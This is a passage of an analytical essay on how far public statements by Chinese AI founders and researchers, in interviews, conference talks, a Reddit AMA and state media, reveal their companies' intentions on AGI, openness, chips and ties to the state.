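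The sentence also helped Liang explain why he wasn't raising money, because it described a shortage that money could not fix.

Founders' comments on chip supply varied with their circumstances. Yang, who was raising money in February 2024, told Tencent News that supply had improved and that chips would probably not be a major bottleneck for a year or two. Telling investors that their money could not buy the chips he needed would have hurt his fundraising. Liang's complaint therefore doesn't represent Chinese founders in general, and neither man's remark can be used to measure supply.

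Liang's statement that DeepSeek needed new architectures to get more capability from limited resources gives the critics some support, but the engineering is better evidence. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with slow connections between them, which is what distinguished the H800. The controls seem to have shaped how DeepSeek built its models.

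DeepSeek might have invented just as much with more chips. Liang said V2's new attention mechanism began with a young researcher who studied how earlier designs had evolved and thought of an alternative, which a team then spent months getting to work. He did not mention a chip shortage in that account. DeepSeek also reported training V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally for a year. Its success therefore came partly from hardware that export controls had failed to stop, so it is a poor test of what a company can do without such hardware.

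Settling the dispute requires knowing how much further DeepSeek would have got with unlimited chips, and Liang did not say. The export controls could have both made DeepSeek more efficient and slowed it down.

### Yang Zhilin during a funding round

Yang gave two long interviews in February 2024, as Moonshot was completing a funding round of more than $1 billion. Both outlets had unusually close ties to investors, even for this genre. The investment firm Shixiang runs Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), and its founder, Li Guangmi, was among the interviewers. Tencent News's parent company invested in Moonshot that same year.

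Overseas Unicorn asked Yang whether a model company should tell a story about pursuing AGI or about building a "super app", meaning a product that nearly everyone uses. In ChinaTalk's English version, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang replies that how a company tells its story "depends on investors' mindsets". He then says that the relationship between the two goals matters more to him, and that AGI and products are both ends in themselves.

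This admission doesn't show that the rest of the interview is a sales pitch. The interviewers introduced the word "story", and Yang answered in one sentence before turning to something he found more interesting. He also risked little by admitting this, since professional investors already know that founders adjust their pitches.

If Yang adjusts his emphasis to suit investors, what he says about the balance between AGI and products is the least reliable part of the interview. His answer that both are goals would have satisfied an investor who wanted either, so it barely helps a reader tell a founder devoted to research from one who wants a popular app. His stated hope of combining OpenAI's idealism about technology with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the same weakness.

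His technical reasoning is more useful because it explains particular choices. Yang wanted models that could take in very long texts without losing details. He compared this capacity to a computer's memory, which had grown by orders of magnitude over the decades. He expected fine-tuning, or retraining a finished model for a special purpose, to disappear eventually, because a model with enough of this memory could use a person's whole history to adapt to them without further training. He was also advertising the main feature of his chatbot, Kimi, but a founder with only a slogan would have struggled to connect that feature to so many other decisions.

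He told Zhang Xiaojun bluntly that open models were behind closed ones and that a company with a leading model would probably be unreasonable to release it. He added that companies that had fallen behind might release theirs to disrupt the market. Five months later, Liang took nearly the opposite position in Waves. Founders in 2024 were evidently free to disagree about openness in public, which makes a statement on either side more informative.

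Zhang also asked whether Yang wanted to build China's OpenAI. Yang did not want to make the Chinese version of anything, because he thought a true AGI company would have to be global and could not survive for long in a protected regional market. He also did not want to build another OpenAI, because he thought a greater company would eventually exist, one that paid more attention to its users.

The refusal suited several audiences, including Chinese researchers working abroad and investors who wanted a global market. It is consistent with a plan to sell overseas, but it offers little evidence of how Yang would respond if Beijing asked something of him. Zhang did not raise that subject.

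Yang took much the same positions in both interviews, which suggests that he had thought them through. But he was raising money throughout, so the second interview adds little to the first as evidence of his intent. He was also less open with figures than with ideas. He would not discuss the funding round with Zhang or say when Moonshot expected to match GPT-4. He did tell Overseas Unicorn that AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but that figure helps a founder raise money.

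### Yan Junjie and Zhang Peng

Yan Junjie of MiniMax was more personal in December 2025, when he admitted in a long conversation with Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur and popular talk-show host, that he was afraid of AI. It was an odd thing to volunteer a few weeks before MiniMax's IPO, but a talk show rewards personal disclosure more than a business interview does.

Yan's stated fear of AI is ambiguous evidence of his intentions, however. It suggests that he expects AI to become very powerful, since a founder who expected little from it would be less likely to say he feared it, and this supports the idea that his ambition is real. But that belief is a reason either to build AI carefully or to build it first, so the remark does not reveal what he means to do about the danger. It also makes his product sound impressive.

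Yan's tone was different the following month, after MiniMax had listed and he had spoken at a symposium with the premier. *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, Yang Shasha's interview with him for the state newspaper Global Times, introduced him as one of the entrepreneurs carrying China forward through the world's technological waves. Her headline contains a worry about a financial bubble and advice to concentrate on one's own progress instead. Yan did speak of conflict when explaining the company's name, but as a natural part of innovation. The difference in tone doesn't have to mean he changed his mind, because Luo and the newspaper wanted different things from him.

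Fang Sanwen, the founder of Xueqiu, an online platform where investors discuss shares, interviewed Zhang Peng at length in 2026, when Zhipu had shareholders to consider. The English text, Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, begins with a history of AI in which Zhang explains the perceptron of 1958, the funding collapse of the 1970s and a chess computer's victory in 1997. He comes across as a patient teacher, which can also reassure shareholders who don't fully understand what they have invested in.

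Zhang said that AGI had been Zhipu's goal since it was founded in 2019, and that the company had its own definition of the term. Fang did not ask for the definition. Zhang described one common view, that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across many abilities. Later he mentioned five stages that Zhipu had once drawn up, which run from learning and compressing knowledge through reasoning and self-learning to rudimentary and then full consciousness. He put current models around the middle of the third stage.

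A company could meet the first of these standards with a machine that has no inner life, but the last step of the ladder is a machine that knows it exists. Zhang thought AGI was achievable as long as people define it reasonably, which gives Zhipu considerable freedom to decide when AGI has arrived. He did not include consciousness when he listed the unsolved tasks on the way to general intelligence at the forum in Changsha.

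Zhang's account of the early years also complicates the founding story. He said that GPT-3, released in 2020, convinced the team that large language models might be a turning point, and that Zhipu focused in its first years on academic applications and some services. The founders may well have wanted AGI in 2019 without knowing how to pursue it. But Zhang was speaking seven years later, when AGI had become part of the company's pitch to investors, so his recollection is weak evidence of what they intended then.

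Fang got a more revealing answer when he asked whether research spending was meant mainly to keep Zhipu's models ahead or to improve its products. Zhang chose the models, because he said all of the company's commercial activity depended on them. He cited programming as a general ability that advances the technology and can also earn a great deal of money. But he also said that Zhipu would take whatever form the market needed. He contrasted an American race to the frontier with a Chinese approach of "laying eggs along the way", which means making each stage useful before reaching the next. Zhang, whose audience included shareholders, gave commercial reasons for nearly everything he discussed, while Liang had told Yu in 2023 that he probably couldn't give one for his research.

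Zhang also adapts to his interviewers. When the Global Times asked him in July 2025 why Zhipu had released its main model openly, he began with the importance of open source to academia and national strategy before giving the company's own reasons. With Fang, he praised DeepSeek's open release for giving researchers and industry the technology for free and for its effect on the market. The two explanations are compatible, but an analyst who read only one interview would form a different idea of why Zhang values openness depending on which one it was.

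### Choices, money and chips

These interviews are most revealing when a founder says what he will not do. In 2024 Liang was leaving applications to other companies. Yang told Zhang Xiaojun that Moonshot had chosen consumers over business customers from its first day, although business contracts were thought safer. Zhang Peng told Fang that consumers were not Zhipu's current focus. Each choice gave up a source of income that a competitor was pursuing, so these choices are better evidence of the founders' priorities than their shared goal of AGI is.

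The transcripts also preserve the founders' own vocabulary, which can help a reader recognise the same ideas in later papers and speeches. Yang uses *diaohua* (雕花, "carving flowers") for research that polishes small details when a larger model would solve the problem. Liang kept returning to the difference between originality and imitation. When a founder drops a favourite term or gives it a new meaning, his thinking may have changed, or he may be speaking to a new audience.

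The interviews are much less reliable on money. Waves wrote in its 2024 introduction that DeepSeek was profitable, but Liang said only that the company set its prices slightly above cost. A small margin on each use of a model may not cover the salaries and experiments that went into making it, and the interviewer did not ask whether it did. Fang asked Zhang about the purpose of Zhipu's research spending but not its size, and they did not discuss the company's losses. Zhang offered a forecast that the world market for AI could reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. Zhipu's published accounts are a better source, since a listed company can face penalties for misstating them.

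The reporters mostly did not ask about ties to the state. Neither Waves interview includes a question about Liang's dealings with the government. Zhang told Fang that Chinese policymakers want AI in every industry, but said nothing about the state-backed funds that had invested in Zhipu. Readers cannot tell whether the founders avoided the subject, the interviewers did, or an editor removed it, so the silence is weak evidence about how close those ties are.

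Chip supply is even harder to judge from interviews, because a founder may have a legal reason to keep quiet. Zhang told Fang that computing power had become easier to obtain as Nvidia produced more chips, but did not mention that the United States had restricted exports to Zhipu by name since January 2025. In Liang's case, Waves reported a reserve of 10,000 A100s, and ChinaTalk added an outside analyst's guess of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation. CSIS reports a later breakdown by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which included 10,000 H100s among those Hopper chips. The H100 was never legally available in China, so if DeepSeek had used any there, Liang could not have given an interviewer a full answer without admitting to breaking American law.

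## Conference speeches and public question sessions

Founders usually know more about training models than the reporters who interview them. At a research conference, many listeners know as much as the founder and some work for competitors, so exaggerating is riskier. But the founder chooses the subject of the speech, and nobody interrupts.

Several leading Chinese AI developers spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, though DeepSeek sent nobody. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tsinghua University and Zhipu co-hosted the summit, and Tang Jie convened it. Zhipu had just listed in Hong Kong, raising $558 million according to Asia Business Outlook. Speakers included Tang; Yang Zhilin of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent. Tang, Lin and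 Yao then joined a panel with Yang Qiang, a computer scientist from Hong Kong. Li Guangmi, the investor who had helped interview Yang Zhilin for Overseas Unicorn in 2024, moderated the panel.

English readers know the event through edited translations. Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心), a technology influencer's account, published a Chinese transcript of about forty pages. ChinaTalk cut it by half, translated the rest and gave only a short summary of Yang Zhilin's talk, which was full of formulas. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has a smoother English version of the panel, in which the speakers sometimes sound more confident. Tang, for example, was sure that a new way of building AI would appear in 2026. In ChinaTalk's version he hopes it will come from Zhipu but admits that it might not, while in Geopolitechs' version he is working to make sure that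 Zhipu leads it.

### The gap with American laboratories

Tang raised the gap between Chinese and American models in his speech, before anyone had asked about it. He said some people might think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but "our gap might still be widening", because most American models were closed. He seems to have meant that China's lead among open models is weak evidence of its overall position, since that comparison leaves out the strongest American systems. He added that Chinese developers were releasing open models partly to make themselves feel good.

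On the panel, Li asked how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years. Yao called the probability "quite high" but gave no number. He said that Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible and often improve on it, as they had with electric cars. His main conditions were a breakthrough in lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips), business customers willing to pay, and more people prepared to take big risks. Earlier, when Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next major change in method if one came in 2027, Yao named OpenAI. The two answers are compatible if Yao expects Chinese companies to overtake the inventor later.

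Lin was more doubtful. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while his own side used most of its own just to meet delivery commitments. He saw some hope in the shortage, because poor laboratories have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together. When Li pressed him for a probability, he said 20%, and called even that "very optimistic". Neither Tang nor Yang Qiang gave one.

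News reports made the group sound more unanimous than it was. Du (2026), in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, wrote that speakers warned of a wide gap that could grow. This describes Tang and Lin fairly but omits Yao's optimism.

The speakers gave mostly practical reasons for releasing open models. Lin said that Qwen's team had built a small, 1.8-billion-parameter model for its own experiments, and that he at first saw no point in publishing something so weak. A younger colleague told him that many students could not afford to experiment on anything larger and a small open model would help them graduate on time. Phone makers later asked for a size in between. Users also found faults that the team would never have noticed, such as an image editor that slightly shifted the rest of a picture when it removed a person. These are good reasons for Alibaba's earlier releases,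 but they don't commit it to releasing the next model.

### Were the speakers sincerely modest?

Lin's 20% looks like a sincere estimate. He first called Li's question "dangerous" and said that people are not supposed to pour cold water on everything at such an occasion. Given that pressure to be optimistic, a speaker who only wanted to please would probably have given a higher number or none. (Geopolitechs has him call the question "tough", which loses this evidence.) He also gave a specific reason for his doubts, from an area he had worked in.

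A sincere estimate can still be wrong, and Lin's will be hard to check. Suppose Yao's "quite high" meant 60%, and no Chinese company is in the lead by January 2031. Lin gave that outcome a probability of 80% and Yao would have given it 40%, so the result would favour Lin's judgement by only two to one.

Tang's remark is harder to interpret. It seems to go against his interest, since the founder of a newly listed company would normally want shareholders to hear that it is catching up. But he was describing China's position, not Zhipu's, and in the same speech he said that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 had been ahead of its Chinese rivals on the day it came out in July 2025. The gap also helped his case for a change of method. He told the panel that a developer could keep adding training data but might spend one or two billion and get very little back. He proposed judging progress by "intelligence efficiency",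 the gain in intelligence per unit of investment. A company with less money than OpenAI would benefit if customers and investors adopted that standard.

By mid-2026 there was some evidence against a widening gap, at least for the best Chinese model. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, written before Moonshot released K3's weights, estimates that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six. That was fewer months than before, although the essay adds that each month now contained more progress. Tang had said only that the gap "might" be widening, and the gap in ability could have widened even if the gap in months had shrunk.

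Some of the modesty could have been a plea for computing power. Li, who runs an investment firm, closed the panel by calling for more capital and more chips for young researchers. Tang suggested that the government could help give people like Lin more time for creative work. But a speaker can ask for help without sounding modest. Yao, the most optimistic of the three, also wanted progress on chipmaking, and an official may prefer to fund a likely winner. Lin asked the state for nothing, and his complaint that deliveries used up his computing power may have been aimed at Alibaba's own managers, if at anyone.

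The Chinese laboratories really were short of computing capacity. A person interviewed for Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says that American export controls have constrained that capacity and that the laboratories "talk about it all the time". If they all complain about the shortage, however, an analyst can learn little about a particular company's intentions from one more complaint.

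Caution before peers and officials explains the modesty least well, since Lin's description of the occasion implies that a hopeful answer was the cautious one. It may better explain some of the silences, such as Yao's failure to give a number. Lin also told Li that he could not, in theory, comment on company strategy. Tang, the host and senior professor, may have made candour easier for Lin by expressing doubt in public first. If so, Lin resembles the hesitant speakers in Kuran's account, and the two men's pessimism is weaker evidence than two independent admissions would be.

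Even a sincere estimate of a company's odds of leading reveals little about its intent, because a company with a 20% chance may try as hard as one with a 60% chance. Lin told Li that he cared more about the value his models created than about their rank, and that he could accept not being the best in the world. But he was an employee, and Alibaba's executives could decide to spend more or less on overtaking OpenAI whatever he thought of the company's chances.

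### Tang Jie and Zhang Peng speak for one company

Tang gave better evidence of intent when he described what his laboratory had given up. He said that in 2019 it was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two ways of handling data about relationships, and that it paused both so that everyone could work on large models. Researchers rarely abandon a field in which they are already respected, so this was a sacrifice.

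The date of the choice is less certain than the choice itself, because Zhang Peng said that GPT-3, released in 2020, convinced the team. Tang may have merged the company's founding with a decision made a year or so later. People often do this when they tell the story of a successful company, but it makes Zhipu look more far-sighted than Zhang's account does.

Tang also said that in 2026 Zhipu planned to keep scaling its models and develop a new architecture for very long texts. It would work on models that keep learning after training, and on combining sight, sound and other senses. He thought machine self-awareness was possible and worth exploring, but acknowledged that experts disagreed. An analyst can look for the architecture in Zhipu's later papers, but would struggle to define progress towards self-awareness.

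Zhang, the chief executive, usually stressed other things. On 30 September 2025, a week after OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade, Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) told international readers that Zhang thought superintelligent AI might exist by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. He considered the concept too vague to predict a precise date. He also said that Zhipu's overseas revenue was growing.

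In February 2026, a month after Tang's speech, Asia Business Outlook presented Zhang to business readers as someone who wanted to turn research into products. He argued that Chinese companies could not easily copy the Western practice of selling subscriptions to AI apps, and that partners wanted systems they could deploy, "not just papers". He described a four-stage process of research, stabilization, delivery and feedback, which Zhipu calls "Paper-to-Product".

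Before the Changsha forum in November 2026, Zhang had put limits on a forecast for foreign readers and discussed deployment for business readers. At the forum, he presented a research agenda as a list of unsolved tasks.

The audience does not explain all of this. The first and last occasions were fourteen months apart, and Reuters was following up on a prediction by Altman. Zhang also consistently avoids fixed answers about the future of the technology. In his Xueqiu interview, translated by Geopolitechs, he said that the biggest constraint on AI, whether computing power, data or algorithms, changes over time.

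The contrast is sharper between Zhang and Tang in early 2026, when both represented a newly listed company. Tang talked to researchers about self-aware machines, while Zhang talked to businesses about delivery. A company with two spokesmen can give each audience the message it prefers without either man contradicting himself. An analyst studying Zhipu's priorities should read the two together, giving more weight to Zhang on what the company will sell and to Tang on what its researchers would like to build.

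### Moonshot answers questions on Reddit

In November 2025, a few days after Moonshot released its reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking, Yang Zhilin and two colleagues held an AMA ("ask me anything") on a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. Anyone could post a question, but the team could ignore questions or discuss answers before typing them, so the session was not fully spontaneous.

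Users asked about a widely repeated claim that the model had cost only $4.6 million to train. In *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Lv (2025) quotes Yang as replying that this "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments".

The $4.6 million figure was flattering, since Lv notes that it would have made the model cheaper to train than DeepSeek's V3. A founder interested only in publicity could have let it stand. Yang's reply is therefore fairly good evidence that he did not want to be judged by that figure, though he may have worried that someone would later disprove it. He also had a financial reason, because investors who believed that $4.6 million was enough might wonder why Moonshot needed so much more. He did not say that the figure was false or give a different one.

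Someone also asked whether a larger model would be closed, and the team gave a half-joking answer. TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5* names Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin as taking part alongside Yang, so reading the answer as his hint that Moonshot's openness had limits would require checking which account posted it. Lv reports that Yang said in the same session that Moonshot would keep to its open-source strategy. The forum's users wanted to hear this, so it was weak evidence when he said it, though Willison (2026) records that Moonshot did publish K3's weights the following July.

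Moonshot AI's own summary, *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap*, reprints six exchanges but does not show who wrote each reply. Despite its title, it credits them all to the "Kimi Team". It leaves out the cost of training and the question about a closed model, so a reader who relied on it would think that users had asked only about features and engineering.

TMTPost's version needs even more care, and its quotations are unsafe to use without checking them against the thread. The session took place in writing and in English, so each answer has one correct wording, but TMTPost words Yang's reply on cost differently from Lv and has him mention "failed experiments" and "endless iteration". It also gives the wrong full name for KDA, a Moonshot design whose name stands for Kimi Delta Attention. The article may be a Chinese report translated back into English.

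The technical answers are the most useful part of the session because the people asking could test many of them. Users complained that K2 Thinking was slow and that its high rankings did not match their experience of it. Yang answered that Moonshot was putting absolute performance first for now and would improve efficiency later. The team admitted that it had already built a model that could take in a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) at once, but had found it too expensive to offer. It also said that ideas related to KDA were likely to appear in K3. Developers could compare each of these choices and plans with the next release.

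A speech can reveal as much as open questioning. Tang volunteered his doubts about the gap in his speech, while the Reddit team could skip awkward questions. The most informative answer at AGI-Next came when Li asked Lin a second time, and a moderator can repeat a question more easily than a stranger on the internet can.

### Yang Zhilin abroad and at home

Four months later, Yang spoke in California at GTC, the annual conference of the chipmaker Nvidia. He gave his talk, "How We Scaled Kimi K2.5", on 17 March 2026 (18 March in Beijing). The fullest account is Hamamoto's *Why Kimi Built a World-Class LLM* (2026), an admiring column on the website of a Japanese company that sells AI services.

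Much of the talk repeated what Yang had said at AGI-Next in January. On both occasions he described Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), which roughly doubled how much Moonshot's models learned from a given amount of text. He also explained how his team had kept Muon stable in a model with a trillion parameters, and how a new form of attention reduced the computation needed to process long texts. By March he had added "agent swarms", in which one model divides a job among many copies that work at the same time. Moonshot had released K2.5, which can do this, in late January.

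Yang's explanation of why efficiency matters is good evidence of what he is aiming for. Hamamoto reports him as saying that efficiency raises the ceiling of intelligence as well as saving money. If the world has only 5 trillion tokens of high-quality text, a model that learns twice as much from each token performs as if it had 10 trillion. A founder who mainly wanted cheaper chatbots could have cited only the savings. Yang also presented a design called Attention Residuals as a step towards Moonshot's next model. The design lets each layer of a model draw selectively on all the earlier layers.

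The two talks differed more in how Yang justified the work. In Beijing he quoted a conversation with his own chatbot, which included the argument that giving up AGI development would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization. In California, according to Hamamoto, he kept returning to "democratizing intelligence" and borrowed a slide from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that showed open models closing the gap with proprietary ones.

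Nvidia was a receptive host for that message, since anyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it. The slide and what Tang had said two months earlier can both be right, because the slide compared open models with closed ones, while Tang was comparing China with America. Open models can gain on publicly available closed models while American laboratories make faster progress in private.

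Yang promoted openness at GTC and again in Beijing within eight days, so he probably does not reserve that theme for audiences abroad and AGI for those at home. On 25 March, a week after GTC, he told the opening ceremony of the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed event in Beijing, that open models such as K2.5 were becoming a new standard. GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026) reports his argument that hardware makers often have to use open models to prove that their products have improved. The difference from his January talk may have more to do with the success of K2.5, which came out in between, or with ChinaTalk's decision to shorten the earlier talk, than with the audience.

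Chinese readers got a different impression of the GTC speech. Li (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*, reported it for the news site Huanqiu as the first full disclosure of Kimi's technical roadmap, and led with Yang's argument that the industry had to rebuild foundations it had used for years. Hamamoto covered the same engineering but also emphasized that anyone could download the results. Both are reasonable accounts of the same speech, which Yang gave only once.

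Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, also speaks for the company in public. She joined a panel on "AI Plus", China's programme to promote AI use throughout the economy. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* summarises the discussion as revealing a shift in China away from pursuing AGI and towards practical adoption. This is not evidence that Moonshot had given up on AGI, even though it sounds like the opposite of Yang's speech at AGI-Next. The summary covers four panellists, including executives from Tencent and a financial group, and does not attribute the shift to Zhang.

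## Statements made to officials and in state media

AI Plus is a government programme, so executives who discuss it in public are also addressing officials who can help or harm their companies. A Chinese AI company must register a chatbot with regulators before offering it to the public. Beijing, as well as Washington, can restrict which foreign chips the company buys. The company also needs clearance from China's securities regulator to list its shares, even in Hong Kong. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported that Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong and that DeepSeek was considering Shanghai.

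In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) cite earlier studies that link political connections to a better chance of listing on a Chinese exchange, favourable treatment in commercial lawsuits and easier access to outside finance. They argue that every Chinese firm, private or state-owned, has to stay on good terms with the party to prosper.

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, is also a well-known example to other founders of the risk of criticising officials in public. In 2020 officials stopped the share listing of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, less than two weeks after Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ma has mostly kept a low profile since, according to Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*. He reappeared at a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. According to Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, he was back in favour and had handled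 his troubles well by not complaining in public.

A founder speaking to officials has good reason to connect his work with economic growth and self-reliance, and little reason to criticise regulators or dwell on the jobs AI might replace. He can do this without lying, because a plan to build AGI is also a contribution to national innovation, and he can choose to describe it that way.

### Liang's two invitations

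Premier Li Qiang's symposium of 20 January 2025 made Liang Wenfeng a political figure, but Xinhua's official English report, *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), names neither him nor any other guest. It attributes to the "representatives" as a group the view that China's achievements of the previous year were hard-won.

Foreign readers learned of Liang's attendance from pictures and video by the state broadcaster CCTV. The Reuters story that Fidelity carried contrasted the youthful-looking Liang with the grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates around him. It took his opinions from the two Waves interviews, but a hurried reader could easily think he had expressed them to the premier.

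The symposium's date supports the modest inference that officials in Beijing had picked Liang before most foreign investors had heard of him. DeepSeek released R1 that day, and the sell-off in technology shares came a week later.

Four weeks later, on 17 February, Liang attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs, but the published record includes no remarks by him. The first English notice, Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025), was a few sentences long and named no entrepreneur. The full official account, which Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025) gives in Chinese and English, names six entrepreneurs who spoke, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, but does not name Liang among them. CGTN (2025) mentions him only as a familiar face in the footage, Geopolitechs'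 *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* places him in the front row, and Sinocism noted that CCTV showed Xi shaking his hand.

Observers inferred Beijing's priorities from the seating and from Liang's attendance. Gordon reported that Chinese commentators made seating charts to work out which companies Beijing favoured most. Probe International (2025) said the seating was deliberate and that Liang's prominent place reflected China's greater focus on AI and other domestic technology. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, counted 31 invited entrepreneurs and wrote that Liang's attendance "demonstrates" that the government has made AI a core part of its national strategy.

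RIETI may be right about the strategy, but attendance is weak support for it. In February 2025 any Chinese leader who wanted to encourage private business would have invited the founder of DeepSeek, whatever that leader planned to do about AI. Ranking industries by their treatment at the meeting would also give the odd result that Beijing cares more about animal feed than language models, because one of the six speakers, Liu Yonghao, runs a feed company and none ran a start-up that develops language models. The seating was ambiguous too. Sinocism treated Ma's place in the front row as a sign of favour, while Probe International stressed that the representatives of Alibaba and Tencent sat further away.

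The seat is even weaker evidence of Liang's own intent. An entrepreneur can hardly refuse an invitation from Xi, so a founder who cared only about AGI and one who cared only about pleasing the party would have been almost equally likely to attend.

Liang's behaviour afterwards could be more informative. *Is Xi's Sudden Embrace of Business for Real* (2025) quotes an unnamed venture capitalist who said that Liang was now spending his time at political meetings and "pleasing officials high and low". If so, official attention was taking him away from research, whether or not his goals had changed. But this is one anonymous investor's opinion, and he gave no details of the meetings.

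Xi's public remarks gave founders phrases they could repeat. He asked entrepreneurs to be full of patriotic passion, strengthen independent innovation and contribute to Chinese modernisation. He also warned that illegal conduct by any type of company would be punished. A founder who used the same phrases a month later might have been expressing a lifelong belief or repeating what Xi had asked for.

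### The premier's guests in 2026

Yan Junjie of MiniMax was the next AI founder to attend one of the premier's symposiums, in January 2026. This time Xinhua named the speakers. The other eight included the chairman of the national electricity grid, the president of Peking University, a choreographer and a world badminton champion. Zhang relayed Xinhua's account in English for Yicai in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*.

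Xinhua reported jointly that Yan Junjie and the other eight speakers all said the previous year had been extraordinary and that China had introduced many practical measures to stabilise growth and improve people's livelihoods. Nine people from such different fields are unlikely to have chosen the same words, so it would be unsafe to conclude from this report that Yan himself praised the government's economic measures. The speakers also made suggestions based on their own fields, but the published account doesn't include Yan's, which could have shown whether his priority was, for example, access to chips or looser rules on data.

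Yang Zhilin followed on 10 April 2026, at a meeting on the economy chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The official English account, Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting on economic situation* (2026), names only Li and reports that the participants reached "a consensus" that the economy had started the year well. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, identifies Yang along with an economist from a securities firm, a finance professor and the chairman of a port company. The guests were there to discuss the whole economy, including AI.

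Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026) singled out Yang as the important guest and noted that senior leaders had now met nearly every major Chinese model developer. As more founders receive invitations, each invitation becomes weaker evidence of how Beijing ranks that founder's company against the others. An invitation may still matter to the company, since investors and local officials notice who has met the premier.

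Founders could be at their most candid in these meetings, because officials can check some of what they hear and the public is not listening. But they could also be at their most guarded, and it is impossible to tell which from the official accounts.

### Yang Zhilin in China Daily

State newspapers print more of what a founder says. Yang spoke to China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, on 25 March 2026 during the Zhongguancun Forum, about two weeks before he met the premier. China Daily's article *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* is available in full in a repost that credits the newspaper's website.

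Two years earlier, Yang had told Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News that he did not want to make the Chinese version of anything. In China Daily, he appears as a spokesman for Chinese AI. According to the article, he argues that Chinese firms are driving structural change in the industry and that their openness gives China "a distinct edge over more closed ecosystems". He also credits decades of investment in Chinese education, from primary school to doctorates, with giving companies skilled people at a competitive cost.

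The two interviews conflict less than they seem to. In 2024 Yang objected to copying an American company for a protected home market. In 2026 he described Chinese companies that lead the world with their own designs, which he could believe in without wanting to run "China's OpenAI". He wanted a global market both times. The emphasis differs, since he presented a purely Chinese market as a limitation in 2024 and being Chinese as an advantage in 2026.

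Some of that emphasis may also come from the newspaper. The article contains five full quotations from Yang, and only the one about openness mentions China. The others concern computing capacity, the economic value of AI's output, the design of Moonshot's models and the scope for overturning technical standards. The praise of Chinese education and the claim about structural change are in the reporter's words. Yang may well have made both points, but an analyst can attribute the wording to him only where the newspaper quotes him, and even those quotations may be translations from Chinese.

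Yang's remarks on computing are more revealing than his remarks on China. He predicted that the bottleneck would eventually be how fast companies can build large "token factories", citing energy costs and computing infrastructure. He also suggested that the tokens AI agents produce could become equivalent to GDP. Chinese officials can supply cheap electricity and land for data centres, and they judge their own success partly by GDP, so a founder who wanted their help would have good reason to describe his product this way. More innocently, he may have picked up the language from Nvidia, whose chief executive has long described data centres as factories that produce tokens. Yang had spoken at Nvidia's conference only the week before.

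Yang changed his position more clearly on openness. In 2024 he thought that companies that had fallen behind might release their models, but that a leader probably should not. He now predicted that open systems could dominate if they became as capable as closed ones. This fits Beijing's enthusiasm for open models, but it also suits Moonshot, which trailed the American leaders, so he would not have needed political encouragement to change his mind.

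The article does not mention AGI or American export controls, although Yang had talked about AGI to researchers in January. As with the magazine interviews, readers cannot tell who left these topics out.

It is even harder to know whose words appear in an article that the party's newspaper, People's Daily, published under Yang's name. According to a note, the article was compiled and edited from an interview with one of the newspaper's reporters. It ends with the hope of contributing "greater Chinese insights and strength" to global innovation. Chinese officials constantly use a very similar phrase about contributing Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength to the world. Yang presumably accepted the wording, but the reporter could have supplied it, and Yang would have had little to gain by asking for its removal.

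### What party clauses reveal about private firms

Lin and Milhaupt examined a more formal way for companies to express loyalty. In 2015 the Communist Party began requiring state-owned enterprises to write the Party's role into their corporate charters, and in 2017 regulators issued a template with ten provisions. The policy did not apply to private companies during the study period, so any private company that adopted any of the provisions did so voluntarily.

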